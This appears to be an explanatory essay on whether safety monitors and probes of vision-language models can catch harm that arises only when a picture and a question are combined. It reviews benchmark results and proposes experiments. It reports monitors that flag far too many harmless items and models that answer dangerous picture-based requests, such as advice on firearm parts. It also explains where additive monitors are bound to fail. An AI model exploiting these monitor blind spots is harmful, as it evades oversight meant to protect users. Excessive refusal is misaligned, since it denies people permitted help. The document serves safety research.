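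Researchers could test this by giving several models the same harmful and harmless requests in three forms: text alone, the same text with a blank image, and a version with the key content moved into the image. They would record each request's position along the refusal direction and whether the model refused. Comparing the first two forms would measure the effect of adding a picture, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of having to find the harm in the picture. LLaVA-1.5, Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL would be a good starting set because they respond very differently to a blank image.

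If pictures only add an offset, centring should be enough. If they also bring harmful and harmless requests closer together, centring can't restore the separation. Engineers would then have to train the model or look for a layer where the two groups are further apart.

The researchers should then fix the whole procedure before testing it on models that were not used to design it. For each model, they should compare how often harmful pictures are refused when the refusal rate on harmless ones is held equal. The harmless cases should include sensitive-sounding requests, diagrams and images of different sizes. A procedure that worked on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL but made Qwen3.5 lose a quarter of its correct answers would still need adjusting for each model.

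## Can a monitor catch harm that arises only when picture and text are combined?

Some requests are dangerous only when a picture and a question are combined. The question "How much of this can I give my dog?" is harmless, and so is a photograph of a chocolate bar, but chocolate is poisonous to dogs. A monitor that checks the words and the picture separately could find nothing wrong with either.

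*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of safety judgements that depend on both picture and text. According to Promptfoo's *VLSU Plugin*, a tool for running the benchmark, models often judge a picture or a text alone with over 90% accuracy, but their accuracy drops to between 20% and 55% when they judge the two together. In 34% of the errors, the models had classified both the picture and the text correctly. In the rest, they had presumably misjudged at least one of them, so combining the two is only part of the difficulty.

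### Why two separate scores are not enough

Adding a second question and a second picture to the chocolate example gives four pairs.

| | Chocolate bar | Sealed tin of dog food |
|---|---|---|
| "How much of this can I give my dog?" | Dangerous | Harmless |
| "How long should I microwave this?" | Harmless | Dangerous |

Suppose a monitor gives each question a score and each picture a score, adds the two, and flags any total above a threshold θ. Let D and M be the scores for the dog and microwave questions, and C and T the scores for the chocolate and the tin. The two dangerous pairs have a combined score of

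(D + C) + (M + T),

and the two harmless pairs have a combined score of

(D + T) + (M + C).

The total score for the two dangerous pairs and the total for the two harmless pairs are sums of the same four numbers, so they are equal. To flag both dangerous pairs, the monitor would need the first total to be more than 2θ, and to pass both harmless pairs, it would need the second to be at most 2θ. Equal totals can't meet both conditions, so the monitor must get at least one pair wrong, whatever scores it learns and wherever engineers set the threshold.

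Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its output is the sum of a text part and an image part. A linear classifier given text and image features side by side is additive, because its weighted sum splits into those two parts. They tested one on artificial data in which the correct label depended on whether a "text" vector and an "image" vector had a positive dot product. It was right 52.8% of the time, close to guessing, while a small neural network was right 99.0% of the time.

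A probe inside a vision-language model has a better chance, because the model has already mixed the two inputs. One can write the activation after both as

h = a(text) + b(picture) + c(text, picture),

where c is whatever depends on the combination. A linear probe's score is the sum of its scores on these three parts, and only c can separate the four pairs in the table. The probe therefore succeeds only if the model has itself computed something about the combination. A probe with hidden layers, like OMNIGUARD's, could work out the combination from a and b, but it would have to learn from its own training examples which foods are bad for dogs. Position matters too. If the picture comes before the question, activations at the image tokens can't depend on the question, so the probe has to read a later token.

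The proof doesn't cover every kind of combined harm. In an example from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), a user asks to turn on a microwave and the picture shows a knife inside it. A monitor could give one point for the request and one for the knife, then flag any total above 1.5. This would catch the microwave case, but it would also flag the same request with a picture of a knife on a chopping board. The more requests and objects a monitor has to cover, the more often swaps like the one with the chocolate and the tin will come up.

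High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't prove that a monitor uses the combination of picture and text. Hessel and Lee test for this by running a model on every text paired with every picture. They then replace each pair's score with the text's average score plus the picture's average score, minus the overall average. A monitor that gave the dangerous pairs in the table a score of 1 and the harmless ones a score of 0 would end up with 0.5 for all four. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures designed to require both parts, replacing the scores cut one model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. On seven ordinary classification tasks, it often made little or no difference, even for models capable of using the combination.

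### Overlooked cues and missed implications

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied how models answer harmless-sounding questions that a picture makes dangerous. In their pilot test, a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text and 53.3% of the time when it was in the picture. They call this drop "cross-modal safety drift".

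Researchers sorted 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures by hand. Half came from VLSBench, where the picture is unsafe by itself. The other half came from SIUO, introduced in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), where the text and picture are each safe and every item requires the model to combine them. In 37% of the failures, the model seemed to overlook the visual cue. For example, it gave general advice on communicating under pressure but didn't mention that the picture showed a woman pointing a gun at a man. In the other 63%, it responded to the cue but missed what it meant for safety. For example, when asked about swapping the parts of a "mechanical item", it correctly identified the item as a firearm and then gave the advice.

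These categories describe the model's replies, not its activations. A model may represent the gun internally but not mention it, so a probe might also catch some of the 37%. A detector for weapons in pictures could flag the gun without combining picture and text. The SIUO half is the harder test, but the percentages pool both halves.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that models pay too little attention to dangerous parts of pictures. When the model refused text requests, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention that went to text tokens. When it failed on requests with unsafe pictures, harmful parts of the picture received 2.98% of the attention that went to image tokens. These percentages are shares of different totals. If one word in a 20-word request is harmful, an even spread of attention would give it 5%, so 16.23% is about three times its even share. If 5 of 256 image tokens show the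 danger, their even share is about 2%, and 2.98% is about one and a half times that. The real gap could be much smaller than the fivefold difference suggests, or larger, depending on how many tokens show the danger. The study also compares successes in text with failures in pictures. Comparing successes and failures in pictures would better show whether attention makes the difference.

Their repair is more informative. They took the model's average activations on harmful text that it refused and subtracted its average activations on picture requests that it had wrongly answered. Adding the resulting direction at a layer just before the ones that most affect refusal raised the tendency to refuse much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. They then trained this direction, leaving the model unchanged, to keep its effect on risky requests and reduce it on harmless ones. The table shows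 the percentage of unsafe responses before and after the repair on two sets where the picture and the text are each safe alone. For HoliSafe, any reply without a refusal phrase counts as unsafe.

| Model | SIUO: before | SIUO: after | HoliSafe: before | HoliSafe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7 | 19.8 | 56.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 23.4 | 82.2 | 21.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7 | 41.3 | 79.5 | 13.4 |
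| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1 | 31.1 | 91.1 | 21.9 |

Much of the benefit came from the original direction, which had already reduced Qwen3-VL's unsafe responses on SIUO to 25.1% before the extra training. The share of SIUO replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the repair did more than make the model refuse. But on another part of HoliSafe, where the text is harmless and the picture is harmful, Qwen3-VL still failed to refuse 64.5% of requests, down from 92.5%.

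Some of the other results come from benchmarks that also supplied training data. The researchers trained the direction on 300 requests from VLSBench, so the fall on that benchmark from 34.1% to 1.5% is weak evidence by itself. A direction trained on SIUO instead still brought the rate down to 3.2%, which suggests that most of the gain is real. The harmless training examples were the full set of 217 MM-Vet questions, so the good results on MM-Vet don't show that the model stayed useful, though Qwen3-VL's scores on two other general benchmarks hardly changed. None of these three general benchmarks focuses on harmless requests with alarming pictures, such as a question about sharpening a kitchen knife, where false alarms are most likely.

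The repair adds the same direction to every input, so it can't by itself distinguish risky requests from harmless ones. If it affects them differently, later layers must be responding to a difference already present in the activations. That difference could be the combined meaning of picture and text, which a probe might be able to detect. It could also be something simpler, such as style, which differed between the benchmarks that supplied the risky and harmless requests.

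### Captions that change a picture's meaning

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) presents MuPHI, a benchmark that controls for some of these differences. It contains 1,630 pictures with captions printed on them, 659 of them harmful. One shows a machine printing banknotes above the words "make quick cash", a combination that promotes counterfeiting. For comparison, the researchers put harmless captions on the same pictures.

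A separate model graded the explanations that six open models gave for their verdicts. At least 87.5% of the explanations described the picture adequately, and the same was true of the caption. Only 52% to 76% adequately explained why the combination was harmful or harmless. One model correctly described banknotes coming out of a machine and the phrase "look like a million bucks", then called the pair harmless because it treated the phrase as an ordinary compliment.

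The open models' main error, however, was flagging harmless items. On a balanced test of 96 items, they caught at least 87.5% of the harmful items but passed only 15% to 48% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught fewer of the harmful items (35 of 48) but passed far more of the harmless ones (43 of 48). A model that answers dangerous requests too readily in conversation may therefore flag far too much when used as a monitor.

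This weakness is clearer in matched pairs. The best score by any model with any prompt was 35% of pairs with both members classified correctly on MuPHI, and 25% on Facebook Hateful Memes, where the caption stays the same and the picture changes. Flipping a coin for each item would get both right 25% of the time.

Training on labelled examples raises scores on MuPHI, but much of the improvement doesn't carry over to other collections. Saha and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which averages a score for harmful items and a score for harmless ones, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything. ProCap, a detector designed for hateful memes, scored 89.6 on MuPHI after training on it but averaged 41.8 on three collections of real memes. For a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same two scores were 91.6 and 59.6.

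These drops are partly due to real memes being harder. Qwen models trained separately on each of the three collections averaged only 67.7 on them, so training on MuPHI instead accounts for only about 8 of the 32 points lost. The same comparison for ProCap gives a loss of about 35 points. Detectors trained on labels can evidently transfer very badly, but how badly depends heavily on the model.

On MuPHI, a detector could also learn to recognise encouraging phrases and ignore the picture. A language model wrote most of the harmless captions, with instructions to be positive and to condemn any dangerous activity in the scene. Since each matched pair shares a picture, the caption alone determines which member is harmful. Swapping the pictures as well, as in the chocolate example, would remove this shortcut.

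Saha and colleagues tried to improve transfer by training models to reason in writing before giving a verdict. They rewarded the models for the right verdict and gave a smaller reward if a separate language model judged that the reasoning properly connected the picture with the caption. Scores on unfamiliar collections were 2.5 points higher on average than with training on labels alone, except when the training data was Facebook Hateful Memes, where most scores fell. The reward for good reasoning improved the explanations, but in models trained on MuPHI it changed scores on other collections by only −1.5 to +0.1 points. The better transfer must therefore come mainly from another part of the training.

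### Judges with and without the picture

A more direct way to test whether a monitor benefits from having both picture and text is to remove one. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for robots in *HazardArena*, using pairs of tasks that require similar movements but differ in risk, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. A vision-language model judged whether the robot should go ahead.

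| Judge | Input | Hazards caught (%) | Safe tasks flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Picture and text | 86.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 100 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Picture only | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Picture and text | 83.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 91.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Picture only | 24.2 | 12.6 |

Adding the picture to the text roughly halved the false alarms, but the judges also missed more hazards. Among a thousand tasks, ten of them dangerous, the larger judge would raise about 248 false alarms from text alone and about 137 with the picture. It would catch about nine of the ten dangerous tasks from text alone and about eight with the picture.

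The text-only judges did well because the instructions name both the object and its destination, as in "Place the phone onto the cooktop", so most of the hazard is in the words. The results don't show how well a judge would do if the user said "Put this over there". A judge still has to reason about the combination of "phone" and "cooktop", but it can do so from the text alone.

Some failures had little to do with the picture or the text. Even when given both, the larger judge caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables. In one example it treated the act as harmless, and a clearer picture would not help a judge that doesn't count losing a wallet as harm.

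The robots' own control models were even less sensitive to context. On a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards, one model trained only on safe tasks completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of the matching dangerous ones. Adding examples of refusal to its training cut the completion rate for dangerous tasks to 0.4%. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved safe and dangerous tasks that looked or sounded almost the same, such as handing different objects to a baby. The model may have learned which scenes to avoid without learning what makes them dangerous.

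### Danger that a model represents but does not act on

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) reported in *Compositional Unalignment* that directions that detect combined harm with an AUC of up to 0.99 do not control whether a model refuses. This resembles the earlier finding that the best layer for reading an emotion can be a poor one for steering it. A monitor that doesn't rely on the model's decision to refuse might therefore flag a request that the model would answer.

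The high AUC is weaker evidence that the models had computed the combination. Only one in four text-picture pairs in the test was harmful, as with the knife in the microwave. Adding a text score to a picture score could in principle separate the harmful pair from the other three.

### Models that reason about the combination

Harm can also be spread over several pictures, and models that reason catch much more of it than standard moderation tools do. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested sets of pictures that are harmless individually but together suggest something harmful, such as an overdose. Four commercial moderation services caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful sets. GPT-5.4 caught 76% but also flagged 6% of the harmless sets, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 86% but flagged 19%, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% but flagged 33%.

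The services accept only one picture at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single image. GPT-5.4's detection rate fell from 76% to 59% when it received joined images, so the format probably explains some of the services' poor results.

Lv and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to name the important objects, explain how they were connected and give a verdict. Its detection rate rose from 45% to 92%, while its false alarm rate rose from 4% to 10%. A fairly small model can therefore do this well, at least on test items from the same source as its training data. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the written reasoning and how much from seeing more than 2,000 relevant examples. In *Multimodal Situational Safety*, asking models to reason explicitly about safety helped every model tested, without extra training, which is some evidence that reasoning itself helps.

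Written reasoning takes far more compute than a probe, so a company would want to use it selectively. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, the guard model checks only the conversations that the probe sends on, so it would miss combined harm if the probe scored both the question and the picture as harmless. The company could instead send on every request whose meaning depends on a picture, such as one that asks about "this". It might take less compute to add a short instruction to judge the picture and question together, then probe the activation at the end of that instruction. This approach improved detection in text, but it would work here only if the model could connect the picture and question without writing out the steps.

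### Which failures a better probe could catch

A better probe should catch failures where the model has inferred the danger but answers anyway. The firearm example may be one of these, as may other cases among the 63% where the model detected the visual cue. A probe trained on pictures could also catch dangers visible in the picture alone. But if the model represents the chocolate and the dog without connecting them, there is no representation of the combined danger for a linear probe to detect. Either the original model or a separate guard model then has to reason about the combination.

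Researchers could tell these failures apart with several hundred sets of four pairs like the chocolate example. They would train a linear probe on some sets, at a token that comes after both the picture and the question, and test it on sets with different objects. Within each set, they would make four comparisons, checking each dangerous pair's score against each harmless pair's. Leaving ties aside, any sum of separate scores ranks the dangerous pair higher in exactly half of these. For example, the dangerous pair D + C scores higher than the harmless pair D + T only if C is greater than T, and in that case the dangerous pair M + T scores lower than the harmless pair M + C. A probe that consistently ranked the dangerous pair higher in more than half of the comparisons on new sets would show that the model had computed something about the combination.

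The researchers would run the same sets under three more conditions: with an accurate description of the picture added, with a short instruction to judge the picture and text together, and with written reasoning before a verdict. If the probe does well while the model gives dangerous answers, engineers can use the probe. If it does well only after the description is added, the model isn't recognising what is in the picture. If neither the description nor the instruction helps but written reasoning does, the monitor has to include a model that reasons. If reasoning fails too, the model probably lacks the relevant knowledge, such as what chocolate does to dogs, and a probe on its activations can't supply it.
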